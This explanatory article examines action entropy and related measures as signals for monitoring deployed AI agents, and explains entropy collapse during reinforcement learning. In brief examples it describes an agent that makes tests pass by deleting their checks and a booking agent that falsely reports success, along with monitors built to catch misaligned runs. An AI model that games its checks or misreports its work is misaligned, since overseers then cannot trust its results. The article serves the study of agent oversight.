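# Action diversity as a health signal for deployed AI agents

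## What does it mean to watch the variety of an agent's actions?

An AI agent is a language model or robot policy that repeatedly chooses an action and sees its result before choosing the next. Companies use such agents to repair software, answer customers and prepare insurance paperwork. The software running an agent logs its actions, so anyone with the log can count how often the agent takes each kind of action. Action diversity is high when an agent searches, reads, edits and tests in similar proportions, and low when it does little except rerun one test. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) proposed tracking this diversity alongside older indicators such as cost and success rate, so that engineers notice when an agent's behaviour changes.

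Action diversity is easy to measure, but the same value can mean different things. Low diversity can come from an agent that has mastered a routine or from one that is stuck, and high diversity can come from useful exploration or from confusion. We therefore need evidence to know whether a change in diversity works as a warning.

### One run and its trace

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a function that rejects 29 February as a date. An invented run might go like this:

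| Step | Action type | What the agent did | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search | looked for the function's name in the project | two files contain it |
| 2 | read | opened the file that defines it | the code |
| 3 | edit | rewrote the leap-year rule | file saved |
| 4 | test | ran the project's tests | 41 pass, 1 fails |
| 5 | read | opened the failing test | the test treats 1900 as an ordinary year |
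| 6 | edit | added the exception for century years | file saved |
| 7 | test | ran the tests again | all 42 pass |

*daVinci-Dev* (2026), a paper on training models for software work, describes the usual workflow as finding the relevant files, reading, editing, testing and revising, though agents repeat and interleave these steps.

A log like this is a trace, the sequence of an agent's actions and the observations they returned in one run. Some authors call it a "trajectory" or "transcript". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex produces one. A harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, prompts, memory and stopping rules, sends the model a prompt. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating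 this until the model stops requesting tools. Each pass can leave a reasoning item, a tool call with its name and arguments, and the tool's output. Part of the reasoning item is encrypted, so someone reading the log can see the actions in full but only a summary of the reasoning.

Raw tool calls vary too much to count directly, so researchers first sort them into types. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) sorted 2,822 steps from 120 runs of three software-repair agents into eight types, including exploring files, searching, generating a fix and running tests. 8.3% of the actions fitted none of the types. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduced twelve public collections of traces to between 6 and 42 symbols each. Such short lists make actions easy to count, but they lose most of the detail about what the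 agent did. For example, a good edit and a ruinous one are both recorded as "edit".

The variety of an agent's actions depends on the harness as much as on the model. Cho and colleagues used customer-service traces from four language models to map which actions can follow which, and that single map fitted every model's traces perfectly. They take this as evidence that, within such a set of tasks, the harness shapes the structure of behaviour more than the model does. The map leaves out how often an agent takes each path, so the four models could still differ in the spread of their actions. Even so, an operator who sees the spread change should suspect a new tool or a rewritten prompt as readily as a fault in the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point about testing, that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

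### Where the choices come from

An agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In a language-model agent, the trained model is the policy. After the failed test in step 4, it might give a 60% probability to reading the test, 30% to making another edit and 10% to running the tests again. The agent then picks its next action at random according to those probabilities.

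Training determines how likely an agent is to take each action. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of material chosen for a purpose. In the most common version, the developer supplies good examples, and training raises the probability of the tokens in them. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training such models, describes a case where this only partly worked. Verma fine-tuned a model on thousands of traces in which people searched, judged the results too thin and searched again. On a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway.

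Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on its own attempts. A complete attempt, sampled from the current policy, is called a rollout. A reward function scores each rollout, for example with 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely and those in low-scoring rollouts less likely. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change the policy, so either can make an agent's actions more or less varied.

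### Unpredictability as a signal

The usual measure of variety is entropy, which is how unpredictable the next item in a record is. If an agent has just run the tests eleven times in a row, its next action is easy to guess and the entropy is close to zero. If four kinds of action occur equally often and in no particular order, a guess is right one time in four, and the entropy is as high as four kinds allow. Action entropy uses only the counts of action types in the log. Policy entropy uses the model's own probabilities for its next token or action, so it requires access to them.

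Operators want a signal like this because they often do not know whether a running agent is succeeding. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems. Coding agents were the exception in having quick automatic feedback, which came from compiling and testing their code. Teams running insurance agents learned of errors through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check the output. The agent's own report cannot replace such checks. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may report that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. The action log, however, is available from the first step and takes no extra work to collect.

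Pan and colleagues also found that in 2025, 68% of the deployed agents took ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in. Ten actions give only a rough estimate of how varied an agent's actions are.

Arigbabu treats a jump in tool variety on a job that normally needs one retrieval tool as a reason to inspect the trace, not as a score. The supporting study could not justify a stronger claim. It used 72 synthetic runs built with known patterns and six runs of real agents. All six real runs succeeded, so the study could not compare them with real failures.

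Studies of failed runs disagree about whether low or high action diversity is the bad sign. Bouzenia and Pradel found repetitive cycles in failed repair runs, including identical actions with no follow-up, which would lower diversity. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) cites work by Majgaonkar and colleagues in which failed runs were often longer and more variable. Both findings can be true, because an agent can repeat itself in one part of a run and act erratically in another. An alarm that fires only on low diversity would miss the erratic behavior.

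### Breakdown, misalignment and the stage of the reading

An agent has broken down when it can no longer make progress on a task, whatever its goal. The date-fixing agent has broken down if it reruns the same failing test forty times. An agent is misaligned when it pursues something the developer or user did not intend, however well it works. The date-fixing agent is misaligned if it gets a passing result by removing the checks from the failing test. Its actions could still be search, read, edit, test, read, edit, test, as in the honest run, and the action entropy would be identical. The arguments of the last edit would show this, but they are not included in a count of action types.

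Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, make a distinction similar to the one between breakdown and misalignment. They gave a model each question or task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into bias (the model is wrong in the same way each time) and variance (it is wrong in different ways). They interpret consistent error as systematic misalignment and scattered error as incoherence. In several models from 2025, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. The two distinctions don't quite match, though, because an agent that gets stuck at the same step in every run fails consistently but has only broken down. The researchers also measured variation in results across repeated runs, whereas action entropy usually measures variation in actions within a single run.

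How to interpret action diversity also depends on when it is measured. During training, developers have the model's probabilities, can run the same task many times, and have a reward for each rollout. Low entropy at that stage threatens further learning, because a model that always tries the same thing won't discover anything better. Once the model has finished learning, the same low entropy may be harmless. In deployment, an operator typically has only a single, ungraded run of a task.

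Some services return token probabilities to their customers. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) used them to estimate which categories of request a deployed model handled badly, and the estimates were close for several models but not all. The probabilities may add little for agents. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a study of 2,823 live agent runs, removed the token-probability data from a failure detector on four sets of runs. The detector ranked failures exactly as well without it, and the paper concludes that monitoring in deployment needs structured tool results instead.

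Three separate observations suggested that variety might carry a warning:

- In reinforcement learning, policy entropy can fall so low that the model stops exploring new lines of reasoning, a condition that *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) and other work call entropy collapse.
- After fine-tuning and the training that follows it, models tend to give more uniform answers than the base models they came from, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes; a common name for this is mode collapse.
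- Agents with tools fall into loops, repeating a call with the same arguments and getting the same observation back, and Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, found that looping runs failed more often in all six models they compared, 59.5% of the time on average against 33.4% for runs without loops.

The first of the three concerns token probabilities during training, mode collapse concerns differences between answers, and a loop happens inside a single run. A model could show any of them without the others, so whether they are related needs to be tested.

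### How to judge a warning

A monitor gives each run a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Take 1,000 invented runs, of which 100 fail:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Successful runs | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of failed runs that set off the alarm (60 of 100, or 60%). The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that set it off (90 of 900, or 10%). Precision is the share of alarms that come from failed runs (60 of 150, or 40%). Changing the threshold to make the monitor more sensitive catches more failures but also raises more false alarms.

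AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates failing runs from successful ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random failing run scores higher than a random successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that failing runs tend to score lower. If an analyst treats high entropy as a sign of failure but the failing runs are the repetitive ones, AUROC falls below 0.5, and reversing the sign of the score corrects this. If failing runs are repetitive on some tasks and varied on others, AUROC pooled across tasks can be near 0.5 even though diversity helps distinguish failing from successful runs within each task.

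AUROC also does not reflect the base rate, the share of all runs that fail, and precision depends heavily on it. If the invented monitor still has 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate but only 10 of the 1,000 runs fail, it catches 6 failures and raises 99 false alarms, so precision falls from 40% to about 6%.

Serious misalignment is probably much rarer than that. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported figures from a monitor that OpenAI ran on its internal coding agents for five months. Tens of millions of runs produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour, and no real conversation triggered a highest-severity alert. That is at most about one alert in 10,000 runs, though this excludes anything the monitor missed. If one run in 10,000 were bad, the invented monitor would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every bad run. For rare events,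 some researchers therefore prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which does fall as bad runs become rarer.

An alarm's lead time is how long before the end of a run it goes off. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was trying to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone and kept repeating repairs without changing the network mode. The run officially failed at step 20, but the paper's monitor, which learns from the full content of each step and not from diversity alone, first gave a warning at step 13. A monitor can have high recall and still warn too late. Two simpler monitors in the same study caught most failed runs on three of four benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the runs ended, too late to save much. An alarm for repetition also has an unavoidable delay, because the agent must repeat itself before there is anything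 to detect.

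## How is action diversity measured?

Action entropy is the Shannon entropy of the action counts in a trace. Take the share p(a) of the agent's calls that belong to each action type a, and compute

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where the sum runs over the types. The result is in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In the seven-step run that repaired the leap-year rule, the agent searched once and read, edited and tested twice each. The shares are 1/7, 2/7, 2/7 and 2/7, which gives 1.95 bits. Four types used equally often give log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the most that four types allow.

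Two rescaled versions of entropy are easier to interpret. The effective number of actions, 2^H, is the number of equally common types that would produce the same entropy, here 3.9. Normalised entropy, H / log₂ K, divides by the maximum for K types and so lies between 0 and 1, here 0.98. Its value depends on the choice of K. If an engineer gives the agent twelve more tools that it never uses, counting them raises K from 4 to 16 and halves normalised entropy, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

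### Order

Shuffling a trace leaves its action entropy unchanged. Transition entropy brings back some of the order. It is the uncertainty about the next action for someone who knows the previous one:

H(next | previous) = −Σ p(a) Σ p(b | a) log₂ p(b | a)

Here p(a) is the share of transitions that start from type a, and p(b | a) is the share of those that lead to type b. Four invented traces of eight calls show how the two measures differ:

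| Eight calls | Action entropy | Effective number | Transition entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| search, read, edit, test, search, read, edit, test | 2 bits | 4 | 0 bits |
| search, read, edit, test, read, search, test, edit | 2 bits | 4 | 0.86 bits |
| test, view, test, view, test, view, test, view | 1 bit | 2 | 0 bits |
| eight searches, each with a different query | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

The first two traces contain the same calls, so they have the same action entropy. In the second trace, the agent's next call after a search, a read or a test is split evenly between two types. Six of the seven transitions start from one of those three types and contribute one bit each, so the average is 6/7, or 0.86 bits per transition.

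The third trace looks like an agent that reruns a test and rereads the output without changing anything. Its action entropy is 1 bit, half the maximum for four action types, which is unlikely to cause concern. Its transition entropy is zero because the two actions strictly alternate. But the first trace, two orderly rounds of repair work, also has a transition entropy of zero, so the measure can detect a fixed routine but not whether the routine is making progress.

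Real traces are fairly predictable in this sense. Cho and colleagues estimated the entropy of the labels in 2,000 traces from the coding agent SWE-agent at 2.16 bits. It fell to 1.06 bits given the previous label, 0.80 given the previous two and 0.79 given the previous three. Nearly all the predictive information in the previous three labels is therefore in the last two. Part of the first drop is probably due to turn-taking, because the labels cover both the agent's actions and the messages it receives.

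### What counts as the same action

The fourth trace has zero entropy only because the label for each call is just "search". If the label includes the query, all eight calls differ and the entropy rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the maximum for eight calls. An agent that sends the same query eight times scores zero under either label, so only the finer label distinguishes it from the agent in the fourth trace, which may well have learned something new from each search. But a stuck agent that changes one word of its query each time also scores 3 bits under the finer label.

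*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) shows how much difference this makes in practice. It ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times on each of 19 tasks with simulated tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between repeated runs was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. The argument score also drops when two runs call different tools, so differences in arguments may not explain the whole gap. Most of the extra variety seems to have been harmless, such as a different date format or search phrase, and it was not significantly related to whether the agent got the task right.

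The right level of detail for an action label depends on the agent's tools. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared labels that use only the action's name with labels that also include its arguments, on several sets of tasks. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the command "go to" made up 41–60% of all steps, and only the destination distinguished one of these decisions from another. In AppWorld, where agents call functions of everyday apps, the models used between 173 and 227 distinct functions. There, the function names alone captured most of the relevant differences, and requiring identical arguments separated calls that differed in some minor setting.

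Coding agents can do much of their work through a single shell tool, so their measured action diversity depends on how shell commands are labelled. For the SWE-smith collection of coding traces, Cho and colleagues used the function name as the label. Every shell command then counts as "bash", whether it lists a folder, runs the tests or deletes a file. For SWE-agent, they sorted the commands themselves into groups such as search, navigate, edit and execute. Entropies from the two collections are therefore not comparable, even though both describe software repair.

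### Repeated runs and Arigbabu's framework

Arigbabu combines action entropy with four other signals. Tool entropy applies the same formula to tool calls alone, leaving out steps such as planning and answering. Trajectory entropy treats each whole sequence of steps as one item and measures how varied these sequences are over many runs. Outcome entropy measures how varied the results are over many runs. Information gain is the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the possible answers before it gathers evidence, minus their entropy afterward. Many agents never state such beliefs as probabilities, and Arigbabu advises leaving the signal out when they don't.

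Trajectory entropy and outcome entropy are most useful together. An agent that takes a different route each time but always reaches the same result has high trajectory entropy and zero outcome entropy. Arigbabu considers moderate trajectory entropy with low outcome entropy desirable, provided that success is high and cost is under control. The success condition is necessary because an agent that fails every time also has zero outcome entropy.

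The 72 synthetic runs came from four agent designs, each attempting six tasks three times:

| Design | Mean steps | Action entropy | Trajectory entropy | Tool entropy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| answers directly | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 39% |
| searches | 3.22 | 1.78 | 1.53 | 0 | 72% |
| searches and runs code | 4.11 | 2.25 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 61% |
| plans, then executes | 4.89 | 2.80 | 1.80 | 0.81 | 78% |

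These results show little more than that the formulas respond to the patterns built into the traces, but they also illustrate how pooling can mislead. A single run of n steps cannot have an action entropy above log₂ n, and for a mean of 4.89 steps the average over runs cannot exceed 2.29 bits. The planning agent's 2.80 bits must therefore come from pooling steps across runs, which mixes the variety within each run with the differences between runs. For example, an agent that only searches on one task and only runs code on another has zero entropy in both runs, but pooling equal numbers of the two kinds of call gives 1 bit.

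The six real runs show that the log format can determine the measured entropy. An agent that writes study plans handled three requests in each of two software frameworks, LangChain with an OpenAI model and Google's Agent Development Kit with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both versions had exactly 2.322 bits of action entropy, 2.000 bits of tool entropy and zero trajectory entropy, because Arigbabu mapped both onto one trace schema with five steps: assess the learner, select modules, build a schedule, design assessments and respond. Five steps that each occur once per run give log₂ 5 = 2.322 bits of action entropy, whatever the model does inside them. Arigbabu states that the matching scores are not evidence of identical behaviour.

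Arigbabu calls the signals "descriptive rather than normative", meaning they do not show whether a run was good or bad. If two real systems built on different models can produce identical values because they share a log format, a value is informative only when compared with earlier values from the same agent, logged in the same way.

Another weakness of trajectory entropy is that it counts only exact matches, so two runs that differ by one extra file read count as entirely different. If ten runs all differ from one another in small ways like this, their trajectory entropy is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, the same as for ten runs with nothing in common.

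Several researchers therefore measure partial agreement between runs. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) defines three scores. The first is based on the set of action types that two runs share, the second on how similar the frequencies of those types are, and the third on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Only the edit-distance score accounts for order. This distinction matters because the frequencies of actions can be far more stable than their order. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found this pattern, which they call "what but not when", in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* after running 15 models five times per task.

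Even edit distance compares actions that the agent chose in different situations, because once two runs diverge, their fifth steps may respond to different things. Ma and colleagues instead merge equivalent situations across runs and compare only the actions taken from the same one. In one household task, ten runs of the same model started in the same situation. Five looked around first and five went straight to a countertop, so only 20 of the 45 pairs of runs took the same first action, a score of 0.44. Later, all ten reached a second countertop and acted identically from there. A single entropy for the whole task would not have shown that the runs varied only in their initial exploration.

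With a single run per task, as in most deployments, none of these comparisons is possible.

### Short traces look less varied than they are

The formulas above assume accurate shares, but a short trace gives only rough ones, and entropy computed from them is too low on average. Suppose an agent picks among four action types with equal probability, so its true entropy is 2 bits, and the trace contains only two calls. The two calls differ three times in four, which gives an estimate of 1 bit, and otherwise match, which gives 0. The average estimate is therefore 0.75 bits.

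*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) contains a short general proof. The curve −p log p bends downwards, so its average over noisy estimates of p lies below its value at the true p (this is Jensen's inequality). For K types and N calls the shortfall is approximately

(K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

and adding it back is known as the Miller-Madow correction. With four types and eight calls it comes to 3 / (16 × 0.693), or about 0.27 bits. The formula is itself an approximation: for an agent that chooses evenly among the four types, the exact average shortfall at eight calls is 0.32 bits. At 100 calls the formula gives only 0.02.

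The correction adjusts for bias on average but can still be wrong for a particular trace. Eight calls spread evenly over four types give 2 bits, the maximum for an agent with only four types to choose from, so the corrected value of 2.27 is impossible. The usual version of Miller-Madow also sets K to the number of types seen so far, so it cannot allow for types the agent has yet to use. De Gregorio, Sánchez and Toral (2023) note in *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* that no entropy estimator is unbiased for every distribution.

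A bigger problem for agents is that the basic correction treats successive calls as independent. De Gregorio and colleagues add a term for sequences in which each item depends on the one before. For an agent with two action types that repeats its last type 90% of the time, their approximation gives an underestimate of diversity about nine times as large as for independent choices, because a run of identical calls adds little information beyond the first. Short traces therefore understate long-run variety most for repetitive agents, which are the ones an operator most wants to catch.

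Small samples distort transition and trajectory entropy more than action entropy. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows that the simple estimate becomes reliable only when observations far outnumber categories. Four action types make 16 possible transitions, but eight calls contain only seven. For trajectory entropy, each category is a whole sequence, and there may be millions of possible sequences.

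*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) grouped language models' sampled answers by meaning and found that entropy from ten samples fell clearly short of a reference value from 100. One remedy the paper tested comes from ecology, where researchers use the number of species seen only once to estimate how many a survey missed. Applied to agents, if five of ten runs each follow a path that no other run follows, the estimated coverage is 1 − 5/10, so the paths seen so far would account for only about half of future runs. Corrections built on this idea reduced the error considerably, but the paper tested them on answers to questions, not on agents' action sequences.

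Readings from a monitor that looks at the last eight calls are comparable only with other eight-call readings. An eight-call window will look less diverse than a complete 100-call run even if the agent's habits never changed. Length can also affect comparisons between whole traces. When Cho and colleagues grouped trace features that correlated above 0.8, entropy fell into the same group as trace length. Anyone who finds that failed runs have unusual entropy should first check whether those runs are longer or shorter than the others.

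Some measures of agreement avoid the bias. Ma and colleagues prove that the share of pairs of runs that choose the same action in a given situation equals, on average, the probability that two independent runs would do so, even with very few runs. This probability is Σ p², where p is the probability of each action, and −log Σ p² is the Rényi entropy of order two, which is related to Shannon entropy.

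### The model's own probabilities

Policy entropy uses the model's probabilities instead of the log, and it can differ greatly from action entropy. If an agent moves through search, read, edit and test with total certainty, its policy entropy is zero at every step, but the action entropy of its log is 2 bits. Knowing more about the situation never raises average uncertainty, so over a large number of runs, policy entropy per action is at most the transition entropy, which is at most the action entropy.

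The policy entropy of a single token also differs from that of an action. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) plots token entropy along agents' traces and finds that it tends to jump where an action begins and fall as the model writes out the rest. An average over all tokens therefore obscures the choice of action by including tokens for file names and punctuation. Bouchard and Chauhan score only the tokens of the action, not the reasoning before it. McCabe and colleagues note that commercial providers do not always supply token probabilities.

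Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, computed entropy over actions directly. They used a customer-service benchmark for a shop, in which the agent can call any of 16 tools or reply to the customer, for 17 legal actions in all. They replayed conversations to the model, Qwen3-8B, up to a point where the agent looks up an order, then changed only what the lookup returned. It returned either the true record, an error message, a record with a false order status, or a record with a payment identifier that did not belong to the customer. After each version, they recorded the model's probabilities for its next action.

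With true records, entropy was almost always close to zero. The median was about 0.005 nats (natural-log units), against a maximum of ln 17 = 2.83, and 31 of 53 cases were below 0.01. The false order status produced the clearest rises, including two cases that went from below 0.01 to above 0.5 nats. The wrong payment identifier barely changed entropy. One call later, the median change was back near zero for every kind of fault, so a monitor that sampled entropy only occasionally would have missed even the clear rises.

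The error message often made the model more certain instead. Of the 22 cases where the model had been at least slightly unsure, 15 became nearly certain after the lookup failed, because the model often settled on the sensible step of checking the current state again. Counting the later decisions as well, the error changed the model's preferred action 28 times, 16 of them to a tool that rereads the current state, usually to retry the failed lookup. The false status changed the preferred action 15 times, never to such a check and nine times to an action that alters the shop's records.

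Low entropy could therefore mean that the agent was confidently retrying or that it was confidently accepting a false record. Xu and colleagues conclude that concentrated probability alone does not show whether the agent is behaving correctly. The two cases differed in which action received most of the probability, which entropy does not measure. The study tested only one small model in one domain, and because the researchers replayed a fixed sequence of actions, they could not measure how often the agent would have gone on to fail.

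It is tempting to add up the policy entropies of all the steps and treat the total as the risk that the run will fail. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, explain why this does not work. The chain rule for entropy does permit a sum over steps, but the sum has two parts:

H(all actions and observations) = Σ [ H(action | history) + H(observation | history, action) ]

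The second part is the uncertainty that comes from tools and the environment. The equation doesn't hold without it, because the history at each step includes earlier observations. For example, suppose an agent runs a test that has even odds of passing, then always stops after a pass and always edits after a failure. Its policy entropy is zero at every step, so the action terms sum to zero, but its sequence of actions still has one bit of entropy across runs, all of it from the test.

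With both parts included, the sum correctly measures uncertainty about what will happen in the run, but an operator wants the probability that the run ends well. An agent that is equally likely to open either of two equally good files first adds a bit of entropy, even though the choice carries no risk. If the agent is certain to delete the wrong file, the risk goes up and the entropy doesn't change.

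Even with an actual estimate of each step's chance of success in place of entropy, the steps are still hard to combine. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying the chances gives 1/4, but the true chance that both succeed is 1/2 if they always succeed or fail together, and 0 if one succeeds exactly when the other fails. In ALFWorld, where the researchers could label each step, both models they tested were more likely to succeed at a step when they had succeeded at the earlier ones. Multiplying the steps' average success rates therefore underestimated how often an agent completed more than a few steps without an error.

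## Why does reinforcement learning narrow behaviour, and does entropy warn of it?

Reinforcement learning makes an agent's behaviour less varied because it raises the probability of actions that earned a reward, which lowers the probability of the others. Suppose that after a failed test, a coding agent reads the test with probability 0.7, edits the code with probability 0.2 and reruns the tests with probability 0.1. Reading the test leads to success more often than the other two actions, so training moves the probabilities to 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The entropy of the choice falls from 1.16 to 0.75 bits.

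The next round of training then has less to learn from. Many current methods have the model attempt each task several times and compare the rewards. With eight attempts, the chance that none reruns the tests at this point rises from 43% under the old probabilities to 66% under the new ones. If rerunning the tests is sometimes the best move, perhaps because the failure was a fluke, the model is now less likely to learn that. The chance that all eight attempts make the most likely choice rises from 6% to 27%. Similar attempts also tend to earn the same reward, which leaves no difference in reward for the model to learn from.

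Entropy can fall harmlessly. If one action is always best in a given situation, the ideal policy takes it every time and has zero entropy. Entropy collapse is a problem because the model stops trying different actions before it has found the better ones.

### When a reward lowers entropy

Training methods of this kind give each attempt an advantage, which is roughly how far its reward exceeds the average for attempts at the same task. Most of the studies below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which also divides the difference by the standard deviation of those rewards. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, worked out how one update changes policy entropy:

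ΔH ≈ −η · Cov( log π(a|s), A(s,a) )

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, A is the advantage and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. For a language model, each action is a token. When the more likely actions also tend to have higher advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. This version is for the natural policy gradient. For the ordinary policy gradient, π(a|s)·A(s,a) replaces A(s,a).

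The formula closely matches the three-action example. Training raised the log-odds of reading the test by 0.89 relative to the other two actions. With 0.89 in place of ηA, the formula predicts that entropy falls by 0.40 bits, and it actually fell by 0.41. If the same boost had gone to rerunning the tests, the probabilities would have become about 0.61, 0.18 and 0.21, and entropy would have risen to 1.35 bits. Rewarding an action therefore narrows the policy if the action was already likely and widens it if the action was rare.

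In practice, training usually narrows behaviour, because the answers a pretrained model is most likely to give are often its better ones. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. It stayed positive throughout and closely tracked how fast entropy fell. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's confident answers were more often right, than on hard ones.

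A small number of tokens accounts for much of the effect. At the first training step, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) found a similar concentration over 50 steps of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Average entropy can therefore look steady while the range of options narrows at a few important choices.

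The formula assumes that the update is small and that each action's probability can change independently of the others. Neither assumption holds exactly in a language model, where changing one parameter affects many tokens in many situations. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version that includes this overlap between actions, and the result still depends mainly on the relationship between probability and advantage.

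### Does the model trade entropy for reward?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models of between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. Without any measure to hold entropy up, policy entropy and accuracy R on held-out problems followed a simple curve:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy is 37% when entropy is 0.5 nats, 44% at 0.25 nats and 50% at zero. Accuracy rises less with each equal drop in entropy, and it cannot exceed b − a, its value at zero entropy.

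On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. When fitted to only the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, the curve predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps to within about 1 percentage point. Three training algorithms produced the same curve for the same model.

This makes low entropy hard to use as an alarm. On this curve, entropy falls fastest while the model is improving most, and the model with the lowest entropy is also the best. Low entropy here indicates that more training of the same kind will bring little improvement, but it doesn't indicate a problem with the current model.

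Cui and colleagues note that other studies, with different models or with training data from outside the current policy, saw different patterns. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* shows that a model can improve without a lasting loss of entropy. During training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B received an entropy bonus, an extra reward for remaining uncertain, only when entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped, recovered and then stayed around that level, while accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and ended above that of the model trained without the bonus.

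The same study compared entropy with accuracy on seven benchmarks during training. The rank correlation was −0.89 for programming, +0.63 for following instructions, and between −0.15 and +0.42 for the five mathematics benchmarks. All the training was on mathematics, so the same fall in entropy accompanied better scores in programming and worse scores in following instructions.

Collapse also made the model's confidence less informative. Before training, the model assigned noticeably higher probability to correct answers than to incorrect ones. After training, both were more probable and the gap between them was smaller, especially in runs with more severe collapse. This matters for monitoring because a detector based on policy entropy relies on the model being less certain when it is wrong.

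### Clipping, rounding and random rewards

Entropy can also fall for reasons that have little to do with what the model is learning. One is clipping, a safeguard against large updates. GRPO usually makes several updates from the same batch of attempts. Clipping stops a token's reward from counting once the token's probability has moved too far from its value when the model produced it, typically by more than 20% in either direction. Under this limit, a token that started at 1% can rise to only 1.2%, while one that started at 50% can rise to 60%. Promising but rare choices therefore become more likely only slowly.

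*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the two limits have opposite effects. The upper limit lowers entropy by restricting how much the probability of rare tokens that did well can rise, while the lower limit raises entropy by restricting how much the probability of rare tokens that did badly can fall. In *Revisiting Entropy*, allowing increases of 28% instead of 20% prevented collapse, and entropy rose. Allowing larger decreases produced the worst collapse.

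Clipping is only part of the cause. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary GRPO with a variant that never needs to clip because it makes only one update per batch. In both, entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and ended near zero. Estimates of each token's contribution showed that the updates that lowered entropy consistently outweighed those that raised it. *Revisiting Entropy* traced most of the collapse to tokens with positive advantages and slowed it by giving those tokens less weight.

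Random rewards separate the effect of clipping from the effect of learning. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers by coin toss, so an answer's advantage had nothing to do with its probability. The covariance between the two is then zero on average, and the formula predicts no change in entropy. Entropy still fell because of clipping, which the formula leaves out. A developer who sees policy entropy fall therefore cannot assume that the model is learning.

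Number formats can have a similar effect. Much training software stores probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. To apply clipping, the software subtracts one rounded log-probability from another and exponentiates the result to get a ratio. Exponentiating makes upward errors larger than downward ones. For example, errors of +0.1 and −0.1 turn a true ratio of 1 into 1.105 and 0.905, which average 1.005. Petrenko and colleagues show that tokens then reach the upper limit too often and the lower limit too rarely, which lowers entropy. Their numerical fixes alone brought their agent to 79% on the standard test set of AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps, which was a record at the time.

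### Is entropy a cause or a symptom?

Raising entropy should help if low entropy itself holds models back, but the results depend on how researchers raise it. Cui and colleagues first tried a fixed entropy bonus. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 sent entropy out of control. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but the model did no better than the alternatives.

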